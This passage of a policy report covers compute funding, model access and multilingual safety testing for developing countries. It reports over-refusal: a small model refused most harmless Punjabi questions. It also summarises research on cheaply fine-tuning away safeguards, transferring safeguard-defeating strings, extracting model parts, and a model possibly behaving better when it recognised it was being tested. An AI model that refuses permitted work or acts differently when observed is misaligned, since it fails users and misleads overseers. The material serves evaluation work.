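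**National subsidies.** Under India's programme, private data-centre companies supply chips at agreed prices, and the government pays up to 40% of the bill for users it approves rather than buying chips itself. By the end of 2025 the suppliers had made more than 38,000 chips available, nearly four times the original target of 10,000, at an average subsidised price of around 65 rupees an hour, well under a dollar. Spending has been slower than planned, and the government cut its 2025–26 estimate for the whole IndiaAI Mission from 2,000 crore rupees to 800 crore.

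The programme mainly aims to help Indian firms build models. It let one company, Sarvam AI, use 4,096 chips to train a model for Indian languages. Safety testers need far fewer chips, but they may have to wait behind firms like Sarvam unless the government reserves some computing time for them.

Few countries could copy India's scale. The World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026) counts more than 60 national AI strategies, but only a handful with money set aside for the country's own compute. Canada, with about 41 million people, has just raised its subsidy fund to C$1 billion (Stan, 2026, *Canada adds C$700M to its AI compute fund, favouring home-grown clouds*). That is about C$24 per person, compared with roughly 35 US cents for India's compute budget. Canada will also pay a larger share of the cost when firms use computing owned and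 run in the country, which makes sense only where such suppliers exist.

Grigorian (2026), in *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, argues that indebted governments have little room for such policies and often measure the full cost of them poorly. Country B could still use India's method on a small scale by giving universities vouchers worth a total of $100,000 a year, to spend with any approved supplier on testing and on adapting open-weight models.

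Xinhua reported that participants at Bridgetown proposed regional chip pools, which would give countries a basic level of compute with help from governments, companies and philanthropies. Sharing would reduce idle time, because ten small teams can keep a machine much busier than one. It would also make access political, because someone would have to decide where the chips go, who uses them first, and whether the host may cut off a neighbour in a dispute.

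About ten European countries share LUMI, a supercomputer in northern Finland, with the European Union's supercomputing partnership. The partnership controls half of the computing time, and the countries divide the other half according to what each paid. A Caribbean or West African pool that copied this rule would give the richest member the most hours. It could instead guarantee every member a minimum number of hours for safety tests and divide the rest by contribution.

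Power supply would affect where to put the chips. An eight-chip server draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, before cooling, so a pool of eight such servers needs at least 80 kilowatts of uninterrupted power. A test can resume after a power cut if the engineers save its progress, but repeated cuts waste time and can damage equipment. The best host is the member with the most reliable electricity and internet, even if another has a stronger political claim.

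American export rules are a smaller obstacle than they seem. The January 2025 rule on model weights, which the Trump administration declined to enforce, would also have limited sales of advanced chips to most countries. But it would have exempted orders of up to about 1,700 chips, and a pool for testing needs perhaps 64. The rules could change again, though, and a pool with a member under American sanctions might not be able to buy chips at all.

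A developer or cloud company can donate compute credits quickly and at little cost to itself. The donor decides who receives the credits, which models they cover and when they expire. OpenAI, for example, has offered researchers up to $1,000 in credits that expire after a year. The full $1,000 would pay for two-thirds of the model use for the 150,000 questions. Because donors have a conflict of interest when their own models are tested, credits are best for trying out a method.

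UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a global fund for AI capacity-building in *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), a report to the General Assembly. The report divides countries into five tiers, from those with almost no AI skills or equipment to those that develop leading models. The fund would start with $1–3 billion and spend it mainly on the lowest tier, to give each country a minimum of skills, compute, data and models, along with a national strategy and international partnerships. Guterres put the target at $3 billion in a speech in New Delhi in February 2026.

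The lowest-tier countries would get a small amount of local compute and rent the rest, an arrangement close to what a testing team needs. The plan would allow two to four years to move a first group of countries up a tier. If the fund spread $3 billion evenly across the 92 states that the UN classes as vulnerable, each would receive about $33 million, enough to cover Country B's testing budget for 33 years.

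A steering committee of donors, UN bodies, recipients' representatives and others would guide the fund's operations, and independent experts would assess the projects. The plan doesn't set the number of seats for recipients, so they could have a lot of influence over decisions or very little. The board of the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which the report offers as a model, includes governments that receive its grants. Developing countries should ask for at least that level of representation before the rules are final.

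Raising the money is the harder part, because every contribution would be voluntary. One suggestion is for technology platforms to donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. Even at the higher rate, raising $1 billion would require $2 trillion of transactions. The report compares this with a charge on airline tickets that has raised more than $2.5 billion for global health since 2006, but governments made airlines collect that charge. Other suggestions include bonds that donors repay over many years and cancelling debt in return for spending on AI.

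Past funding announcements are a reason for caution. A summit in Rwanda in 2025 resolved to create a $60 billion African AI fund, and the Secretary-General's report warned that several such announcements didn't identify where the money would come from. In October 2026 the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) were starting their AI 10 Billion Initiative in five countries while still looking for money (Whitehead (2026), in *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation*). A month later the bank's former president, Akinwumi Adesina, proposed another fund, of $10 billion (Whitehead (2026), in *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund to Put Africa at the Front*).

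Country B should therefore rent compute from its own budget this year and treat anything from a fund as extra. If the global fund opens, it would release some grants only when countries reach agreed milestones. Country B should propose a milestone such as a published test of a widely used model in a national language, rather than the number of chips installed. Chips are easy to count, but counting them would reward a country for a server that nobody uses.

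## Getting access to models

Model access is what an outsider is allowed to do with a model, from sending it questions to inspecting its weights. Country B's testers can rent chips from dozens of companies, but only OpenAI can let them look inside OpenAI's closed models. With an ordinary account, they can check whether a chatbot gives false polling dates today, but not how well the same model writes propaganda with its filters off or what next month's version will do.

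### What each kind of access allows

| Access | What a tester can find out | What stays unknown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public interface | Whether the product gives wrong or harmful answers to the questions asked | What the model could do without its safeguards |
| Higher limits or fewer filters | How capable the model is, and how much the filters prevent | Abilities that questions alone don't bring out |
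| Right to adapt the model | Whether further training removes safeguards or reveals hidden abilities | Why the model behaves as it does |
| Sight of internal workings | How likely rare answers are, and some of the causes of a fault | What was in the training data |
| Full weights | All of the above, on a copy that nobody else can change | How the company's finished product behaves, with its own filters and tools |
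| Testing before release | Faults, while the company can still fix them or delay the release | Later changes, and how the public will use the model |

Testing before release is a matter of timing, so a company can combine it with any other row.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes two problems with testing only the product on sale. Its safeguards can hide what the model is capable of, and usage limits may stop testers from asking enough questions. Country B's ten-language test needs 30,000 calls to each model, which would take 30 days at a limit of 1,000 a day. The company can raise the limit. It can also switch off its filters, the separate programs that check questions and answers, or supply a "helpful-only" version of the model that it hasn't trained to refuse harmful requests.

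Testers can learn more by fine-tuning a model, which means training a finished model further on new data. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues (2023) undid the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents, through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. A tester who isn't allowed to fine-tune a newer model can't check whether a customer could undo its safeguards in the same way. If the company screens the training examples, the tester learns how well the screening works but not what the model would do without it.

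Even a limited view of a model's internal workings can save testers a great deal of work. A language model gives each possible next word a probability and usually picks one partly at random. Suppose a chatbot gives the wrong polling date once in 1,000 times. If a million voters ask, about 1,000 get the wrong date. Testers who ask three times will almost certainly miss the error, and they would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. If the company shows them the probabilities, they may be able to work out the error rate from a single short answer. This works less well for models that reason at length before answering, because the reasoning varies too.

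Testers with fuller access can use a program to search for inputs that defeat a model's safeguards, instead of guessing which inputs might work. They can also look inside the model for signs that it is deliberately doing badly on a test.

### What questions and answers miss

Researchers call access "black-box" when testers can only ask questions and read the answers, "white-box" when they have full access, and "grey-box" when they have something in between. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so black-box testers can easily miss rare failures and hidden triggers. These testers also can't study a filter separately from the model behind it. A developer who knows the questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault. Country B should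 therefore send a company only the election questions the chatbot got wrong, never the whole set.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box testing as the minimum that auditors need, because it gives concrete evidence about the system in use and works on any model. It is close to ideal for checking whether a model gives voters the right polling dates, since voters also see only the answers. But the paper goes too far in calling the results "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system behaves in practice. According to Charnock and colleagues, the British evaluator Apollo Research raised the possibility that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had low deception rates partly because it recognised that it was being tested.

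Charnock and colleagues add two things that outsiders need besides the model itself, namely information and time. They combine all three into levels:

- **Level 1:** black-box access, including a version with fewer safeguards, and basic facts such as the model's standing instructions
- **Level 2:** fine-tuning, probabilities and a detailed account of the company's own tests
- **Level 3:** white-box access, full internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data

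They set a minimum of 20 business days of access for the first two levels and a longer minimum for the third. The 20-day figure comes from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. In practice, Apollo Research and the British institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. No outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed frontier model when the paper came out, so the evidence for Level 3 comes from open models.

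Charnock and colleagues count ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues list it only under fuller access. Because the labels vary, Country B should state exactly what its testers could do when it publishes a result.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions. They propose four levels of assurance and consider the top two not yet feasible. A ten-person team at a communications regulator can't do such an audit, but a health ministry can ask a supplier for one before signing a contract. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments put audit requirements into their purchasing rules.

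### Who has access now

The British and American institutes have the best-documented access of any outside testers. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic have given both institutes several versions of their safeguards, along with design details and known weaknesses. The companies provide this access voluntarily. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that the institute is not seeking to impose requirements on developers. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the American framework for testing models' hacking abilities, finished in August 2026, is also voluntary.

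Britain briefly lost access to models in September 2026, which shows how little a voluntary arrangement guarantees. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) traces the request for US review to the Office of the National Cyber Director. An American official said the White House wanted this "because they're American companies". Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the British institute and limited it to organisations in the United States.

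Small organisations can get access to models before release if they know a subject unusually well. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological threats, has tested several OpenAI models before release, including GPT-5.6 Sol, and has published reports independently of the developer. Apollo Research and METR, an American nonprofit, have also done such tests. All three work mainly in the United States or Britain, close to the companies.

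Companies also recruit individuals to test their models. OpenAI used more than 100 outside testers with backgrounds in 29 countries for GPT-4o in 2024. Some may well have come from developing countries, but testers whom OpenAI chooses and instructs have much less freedom than an institute that decides what to investigate. Academic programmes, such as OpenAI's research credits, mostly pay for access to models already on sale.

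When Anthropic restricted Mythos in April 2026, it gave a preview version to about 50 organisations so that they could find flaws in their own software. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* includes a Financial Times list of 14 of those countries, of which India is the only developing country.

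Anthropic estimated that, for most of these partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A water company serving three million people in Country B would find it hard to qualify, even if it badly needed the help. The partners received the model so they could defend their systems, and this gives them no particular role in judging whether the model is safe. But Anthropic named safety testers among the groups it wanted to add next, so Country B has a reason to apply.

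No developing country's government is publicly known to have an agreement to test frontier models before release, including Kenya, which belongs to the international network. Kenya could cite the demand for evaluator access in the Finnish–Norwegian Call, which it signed, and ask the other signatories to help its testers qualify.

Public access can also end suddenly. On 12 June 2026 the US government barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including the company's own foreign staff. Anthropic said it had to switch off both models for every customer to comply (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). A tester in Country B halfway through a study of Fable 5 would have lost at least 18 days. Testers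 should save every answer as they go, with the date and model version.

### Three substitutes

Country B's engineers can fine-tune and inspect open-weight models without asking permission, although the best ones, mostly Chinese, are some months behind the closed models. A team without enough chips may be able to use the National Deep Inference Fabric, an American academic project that hosts open models and lets researchers examine their internal workings over the internet.

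Testers can use an open model to find leads about a closed one, but they have to check them. Andy Zou and colleagues (2023) used open models to find strings of text that defeated safeguards, then tried the same strings on commercial chatbots. The strings often worked on GPT-3.5 but rarely on Claude 2. Country B could likewise try election questions on an open model and then on a closed one. If both models make the same mistakes, engineers can look for the cause inside the open model. That cause is a reasonable guess for the closed model too, but it could be wrong because the two companies used different data and training.

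Open models are also worth testing for their own sake. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. If any of those companies publishes its weights, both Country B's testers and criminals will be able to study the model fully.

**Joint testing.** Country B can write the questions and mark the answers while a partner institute with access runs the model. This is the only one of the three substitutes that can give Country B new evidence about an unreleased model. But the partner decides which tests to run, and its agreement with the developer may stop it from sharing the model's answers. Country B should follow the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) so that the partner can use its questions without rewriting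 them. It should also agree in advance that it may publish its questions and its own markers' scores once the model is on sale.

Developers usually publish a system report on a new model's abilities, risks and safeguards. It is often the only source on tests that outsiders can't run, such as those on biological weapons. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI accountability through better third party evaluations* reports that Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, complained that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". Brundage and colleagues add that outsiders can rarely tell from public information exactly how a company ran a test, or whether it softened or withheld bad results.

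A system report is still useful for finding gaps. If it covers persuasion only in English, Country B can test other languages itself and ask the company why it left them out. The testers should also check whether the scores come from a model with its safeguards on. If so, a low score might mean that the safeguards work, even though the underlying model is dangerous.

### Why developers restrict access, and the replies

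Developers have good reasons for some of their limits on access. An evaluator with a helpful-only model could use it to plan a cyberattack, and a leaked report on weak safeguards would help anyone trying to get round them. Even public access can reveal trade secrets. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues (2024) recovered part of two older OpenAI models for under $20 by analysing probabilities from the public interface, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response. Outside tests also take up staff time and can delay a release.

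The Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, accepts in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) that outside tests can add independence and expertise, but only "where appropriate", which leaves the decision with the company being tested.

Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of the dangers with methods that other industries already use. A company can vet evaluators, have them sign confidentiality agreements, give them accounts that expire, and log what they do. It can show them the most sensitive documents in a secure room. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which testers run almost any experiment on the company's servers but can't copy the weights.

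These replies are more convincing for a well-funded evaluator in London than for Country B. Sending two engineers to a secure site abroad for four weeks might cost $14,000 in flights and hotels, more than a quarter of the team's travel budget, and the engineers would need visas. Remote testing on the company's servers would suit the team much better. Open Philanthropy, an American funder, expects tighter security to make access harder for outside evaluators, who already face significant limits. Vetting would not have helped in June, because the American order covered every foreign national.

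Tech Policy Press's *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund, so that no evaluator relies on funding from the company it is testing. The Frontier Model Forum would start the fund. Developing countries should ask for a say in who receives the money, because companies that choose their evaluators jointly could still favour lenient ones.

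Protecting testers from legal action requires little from developers. A tester who tries to defeat a chatbot's safeguards often breaks the terms of use, and the company can close the account or sue. In March 2024 more than 100 researchers signed an open letter asking AI companies for a "safe harbour", a promise not to punish research done in good faith. Brundage and colleagues support a limited version for testers who follow established good practice. If a safe harbour had no conditions, attackers could easily use it as an excuse.

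Existing protections cover only part of the problem. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to bring charges under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research, but that policy doesn't stop a company from closing a researcher's account. The EU code goes further by having signatories promise not to retaliate legally or technically against independent evaluators who meet set conditions, such as leaving users' private data alone. Signatories may normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by no more than 30 business days. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the companies that have signed the code, while Meta refused.

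Country B can pass its own law to protect testers, as Belgium did in 2023 for people who find and report security flaws. This would remove the risk of prosecution at home, but a company in California could still close the team's account. The team therefore also needs written permission from each company.

### Terms to ask for

A small tester is unlikely to get white-box access, and most of its work doesn't require it. Country B should first ask for the access its election test needs.

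| Term | What to ask for | What to accept if the company refuses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | Higher limits, a version with fewer filters, and written permission to try to defeat the safeguards | The public product with higher limits and the same permission |
| Time | 20 business days with a fixed version, and a retest after any correction | Ten business days, with fewer languages |
| Publication | The company may check facts and ask the team to remove dangerous details, but can't veto the report | A short delay with a fixed end date |
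| Changes | Notice before changes to the model, its instructions or its filters | A version number, and notice on the day of the change |

Permission to try to defeat the safeguards should name the accounts and kinds of test it covers, so that the company's security staff don't block the team during testing. The version tested should be as close as possible to the one voters will use, with the same tools and settings. SecureBio does this in its own tests before release. If the team also gets a version with fewer filters, it should report the two sets of results separately.

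The team should have access to the model at least ten weeks before the election. Testing takes 20 business days, the company has 30 days to respond and the retest takes a week, which adds up to a little over nine weeks.

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends publishing enough detail for others to judge a test's quality and, where feasible, repeat it. Country B should also insist on one exception to any delay. If a chatbot is giving out the wrong polling date two weeks before the vote, the electoral commission must be able to warn the public the same day, since a 30-business-day wait would end well after the election.

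Companies will probably resist giving notice of every change, because they sometimes have to alter filters within hours to stop an attack. But a result can go out of date within days. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state the conditions under which they hold and to lapse when those conditions change. Country B can watch for such changes by asking each chatbot the same 50 questions with fixed answers every morning until polling day. At the price assumed for the larger test, this costs about 50 cents a day per chatbot in each language, and a simple program can compare the answers from different days.

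## Testing models in local languages and settings

Developing countries can gather evidence of unsafe answers in local languages more cheaply than the leading developers can, and they need only the public version of a model to do it. A nurse in Kano, in northern Nigeria, can quickly see that a chatbot's medical advice in Hausa is dangerous, while an engineer in California would need a translation and someone who knew the local remedy in question. At Bridgetown, Guterres cited the UN panel's brief when he warned that models can be less safe in many languages, "from African languages to Caribbean creoles", allAfrica reported.

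### Why English safety training may not carry over

Developers usually train a language model first to predict text, much of it in English, and then teach it how to behave, partly by showing it harmful requests paired with good refusals. Most of these examples are in English too. To refuse the same request in Hausa, the model has to connect the Hausa words with a danger it learned about in English, and this works less well if its training text included little Hausa.

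Hausa is a low-resource language, meaning it has little digital text for training and testing models. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 studies of safety in such languages. It attributed safety problems to uneven coverage in the first stage of training and a shortage of examples from native speakers in the second. Some harms also have no English equivalent. The review cites Inuwa-Dutse (2025), who found that an open-weight OpenAI model answering in Hausa presented toxic local products as safe for people.

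Adapting a model to a new language can weaken its safeguards even when all the new training examples are harmless, according to the same review. If Country B adapts an open-weight model to its main language, it should then test the model's safety again.

The leading developers accept that there is a problem. In *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), which mainly concerns weapons and hacking, their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, says that the cause is still unclear. It may lie in the models, their filters or both, so the forum recommends testing the two separately.

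### From the first studies to current models

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *All Languages Matter*, made the first large comparison of model safety across languages. They asked four models 2,800 questions about 14 kinds of harm in ten languages, and had professional translators correct the machine translations. ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 1.0% of the questions in English, 18.3% in Hindi and 37.4% in Bengali. Across the four models, the average share of unsafe answers was 8.0% in English and 22.9% in the other languages.

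ChatGPT also graded the answers, after Google Translate had translated them into English. Three people checked 1,400 of its grades and found 88.5% of them correct. With that many errors, the 1.0% for English is only a rough figure, but grading mistakes are unlikely to explain a gap of 36 points. Telling ChatGPT to think in English before replying cut its unsafe answers in other languages by 42%, so at least part of the problem was easy to fix.

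These results describe the models of 2023, and the pattern has since become less regular. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tested five families of commercial models in ten languages. They asked each of 315 questions ten times in each language and collected 1.9 million answers. Of the 61 combinations of model and randomness setting, 22 did worst in English, including all 16 for xAI's Grok and all four for DeepSeek. OpenAI's models more often followed the older pattern and did worst in Swahili or Javanese. A tester who assumes that models are always safest in English could miss more serious failures there.

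For *IndicSafe*, a test of models for South Asia, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) wrote 500 prompts in English on subjects such as caste, religion and health, and native speakers translated them into 12 languages. Ten models produced 60,000 answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o graded them all, and 18 bilingual annotators checked 3,000. The share of unsafe answers ranged from 1% for Grok-3 to almost 50% for Qwen 1.5, a small and much older model. Some models were also too cautious. A small Mistral model refused 61.6% of harmless questions in Punjabi. Such refusals keep useful answers from people without making anyone safer.

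In Pattnayak and Chowdhuri's main result, the same prompt got the same grade in all 12 languages only 12.8% of the time. This sounds worse than it is, because one differing grade breaks the agreement. If each language independently had an 85% chance of getting the usual grade, all 12 would match about 14% of the time.

*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on Africa. It covers Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. The researchers began with realistic situations in each country and attached two harmless and two harmful requests to each situation, so a model couldn't do well by refusing everything on a sensitive subject. Three native speakers labelled every prompt, and the test set has about 1,000 prompts per language. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 2,500 answers from each tested model on a 100-point scale.

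| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 36.0 | 78.0 | 16.4 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

The safety gap is about 2 points for the strongest model and more than 40 for the two smallest. This matters a good deal for poor countries, because small open-weight models are the ones a clinic could afford to run on its own machine. The top score deserves some caution, since OpenAI made both the model and its grader, and automatic graders can give higher scores to models from their own family.

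The weaker models often failed to help with a harmful request only because their answer made no sense. Researchers at the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Cameroon saw the same effect in Yoruba, and they warn in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) that poor comprehension reduced the number of harmful answers without making the models safe. An update that improved a model's Yoruba could therefore make it more dangerous. Zhang and colleagues found that only about 2% of Grok's answers showed a failure to understand, so the problem probably affects mainly weaker models.

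There is far less evidence for the Caribbean. *Evaluating Cultural Awareness of LLMs for Haitian Creole* (2026) covers culture rather than safety, and most of the small and medium-sized models it tested could not write more than a few coherent sentences. Developers would probably learn more from a modest safety test in a Caribbean creole than from another one in Hindi.

### Singapore's exercise and the joint tests

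Researchers can't write test questions about harms they have never heard of. In late 2024, Singapore's digital regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence tried to find such harms through a red-teaming exercise, in which people deliberately look for a system's faults. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), 54 specialists in fields such as linguistics and sociology came from nine Asian countries, and another 308 people took part online. Before the test, participants from each country chose the kinds of bias that mattered most there. India's group added caste to the usual categories, and South Korea's added physical appearance.

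The participants acted as ordinary users and did not know which of the four models they were using. In the first round they submitted 2,209 answers as biased, and trained annotators accepted 1,335 of them. The online round produced another 1,887. In the first round, 69% of the accepted cases were in regional languages, but this doesn't prove that the models were less safe in them, because many participants were probably better at finding bias in their own language. The counts also leave out biased answers that nobody submitted, so an exercise like this can identify faults but not measure how common they are.

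IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes a second exercise, in which more than 80 people from 14 Asian countries tested whether AI applications leaked private data. Observers from the international network of institutes attended, so testers from non-member countries could meet them.

The network's members have also run joint tests to work out a common method. The first, in November 2024, used one model and mostly measured ability in subjects such as mathematics. According to Korea AISI, South Korea's institute, the test showed that models could be tested across languages but that the methods needed to match. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second test, which Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* first reported in February 2025.

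*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including Swahili, Farsi, Malay and Telugu. Kenya was the only developing country to take part. An automatic grader marked the answers, and people at the institutes then checked them.

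On average, people accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Answers in most other languages scored slightly lower than those in English, by at most about 10 to 15 points. Scores were lowest for resisting deliberate manipulation, at about 50% in Japanese, Korean and Swahili for at least one of the models. On privacy, however, answers in English scored lower than those in several other languages.

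The automatic grader's errors may be the most useful finding for a new team. The grader disagreed with people on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones. Its most common error was accepting an answer because it opened with a warning, even though the answer then gave the harmful information.

### How to run a local test

Suppose Country B's health ministry has to decide whether to renew its contract for a chatbot that advises patients. It tests the chatbot for advice that could injure someone, in a rural clinic where people type on cheap phones. The ministry should set its limit before it sees any results, for example by deciding not to renew if more than 5% of the answers in the main local language are unsafe.

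In a country with many languages, the team should choose which ones to test mainly by how many patients speak each. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026), which sorts African languages into four levels of readiness for safety tests, can also inform the choice. The team should also check that the chatbot can write the language, since otherwise most of the output tested will be gibberish.

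Nurses and patients should write the questions in the local language, using the spellings and medicine names that people use. Starting from an English list would leave out harms that nobody in an English-speaking country has come across. The team can then translate the questions into English for comparison and ask a second speaker of the language to check the translation. The team should write 600 questions and keep half of them secret for a later test.

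The team should put the other 300 questions to the ministry's chatbot and to two alternatives, because a high score for one model is less useful if the ministry has nothing better to buy. It should use the same settings as patients and record the date and version. Asking each question several times also helps, since Zhang and colleagues found that answers varied more in low-resource languages.

People should mark the answers without knowing which model wrote them. A Hausa study, *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), has a scheme that is easy to copy. It separates three judgements:

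- whether the answer is safe or unsafe
- whether a reply to a harmless question is helpful, partly helpful or a refusal
- whether the quality of the language is high, medium or low

Three models answering each question once in two languages produce 1,800 answers. Two markers who each spend two minutes on every answer need 120 hours in total, which costs $600 at the $5 an hour assumed in the earlier budget. Nurses may cost several times more, but a test of this size still doesn't need an automatic grader.

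A grader is useful when the team wants to repeat the test every month, but the team should first compare its ratings with people's on a few hundred answers in each language. Simple agreement can mislead. If 12% of answers are unsafe, a grader that calls everything safe agrees with people 88% of the time but misses every unsafe answer. Researchers often use Cohen's kappa instead, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri's grader scored about 0.64, and Zhang and colleagues' scored about 0.80 or slightly higher. The team should also count how many unsafe answers the grader missed.

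After marking, the team should send the unsafe answers to the developer with English translations, wait the planned 30 days, and retest with the secret questions in case the developer has corrected only the examples it received. The team can then publish the results by language and type of harm, with the rate of disagreement between markers. It should leave out any wording that would help someone misuse the model, especially if the fault remains.

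### What 12% against 4% means

Suppose the ministry's chatbot gave 36 unsafe answers to the 300 questions in the local language (12%) and 12 to the same questions in English (4%). Other questions of the same kind would have given slightly different figures. The usual margin of error for a percentage is 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n), where p is the share of unsafe answers and n the number of questions. For the local language, this is 1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 300), or about 3.7 percentage points. For English it is 2.2 points.

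The margin for the difference is the square root of 3.7² + 2.2², which is 4.3 points.

| Quantity | Result | 95% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe in the local language | 12% | 8.3% to 15.7% |
| Unsafe in English | 4% | 1.8% to 6.2% |
| Difference | 8 points | 3.7 to 12.3 points |
| Ratio | 3 times | 1.6 to 5.7 times |

If the team repeated the test many times with new questions, about 95% of the ranges it calculated this way would contain the true value. The simple formula is a little inaccurate for low percentages. A better one, the Wilson interval, gives 2.3% to 6.9% for English.

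The range for the difference is well above zero, so chance in the choice of questions is unlikely to explain the gap. The local result is clearly over the ministry's 5% limit. The English result may be over it too, because the true rate could be almost 7%.

The team asked the same questions in both languages, so it can estimate the difference more precisely by comparing the two answers to each question. Suppose 8 questions got an unsafe answer in both languages, 28 only in the local language and 4 only in English. The difference is still 8 percentage points, but the margin of error falls to about 3.6 points.

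The ministry can conclude that this version of the chatbot gave unsafe answers to these questions more often in the local language, but not that 12% of patients get unsafe advice, because the nurses may have chosen unusually difficult questions. It also can't conclude much about individual topics. If only 30 questions were about pregnancy and 12% of those answers were unsafe, the margin of error would be nearly 12 percentage points. Asking every question three times would give 900 answers, but they would be less informative than answers to 900 different questions.

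None of these margins accounts for grading mistakes. Suppose 4% of answers were unsafe in each language, and an automatic grader caught 90% of them. If it also wrongly flagged 9% of the safe answers in the local language but only 0.4% in English, it would report unsafe rates of about 12% and 4%, and the whole gap would come from the grader. Human markers can cause a smaller version of this error if one group is stricter than the other, so the same bilingual people should mark both languages.

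### Bad translations, wrong settings and old models

Translation errors can spoil a test that looks professional. Zhang and colleagues used a published set of questions that supposedly had native translations. Native speakers checked 945 of these and found notable problems or worse in 11%. In one, "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car", a harmless request. Across the whole set, translation quality explained only about 1% of the differences the researchers were studying, but it was behind several of the most extreme results, so a team that wants to publish its most alarming examples should check those translations first.

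A test prompt can be translated correctly and still not suit the setting. In the joint test, Canada's institute judged the Cantonese answers as they would apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt tested whether the models would help to infringe the copyright in T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. Country B's health questions could have the same problem if they mentioned a drug that its pharmacies don't sell.

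Results also go out of date quickly. Vij and colleagues published their full account in January 2026, but both models they tested dated from 2024, and Google had already replaced one of them, Gemma 2. The team in Country B should publish a short result within weeks and the long paper later. It can reuse the questions on the next version of a model, provided they haven't entered that version's training data.

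### Where such findings have changed something

Azime and colleagues used their own data to train small models further. Cohere's Tiny Aya Earth became much better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones in African languages. Its F1 score, which falls with both missed harms and false alarms, rose from 75.5% to 86.8%. It also gave more proper refusals and fewer confused answers. A second model improved in some ways and got worse in others. The researchers did this training themselves, so the study shows that local data can improve a model, but not that developers will use such data.

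Singapore has gone further by using a local safety tool in its government services. Government technologists built the tool, LionGuard 2, to filter harmful text in the country's mix of languages. Lemofouet and colleagues report that it did better than commercial filters across 17 tests, and that adding carelessly translated training data made it worse. The filter is small, so a poorer country with fewer engineers could build something similar with a university.

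The effect on industry standards is weaker so far. The Frontier Model Forum cites both the joint test and Singapore's 2024 exercise, and it now advises developers to check automatic graders separately in every language and to use tests written by native speakers. Companies can ignore this advice. According to the forum, MLCommons, an industry group whose safety test covers English, French and Chinese, plans to add Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese, none of which is an African language.

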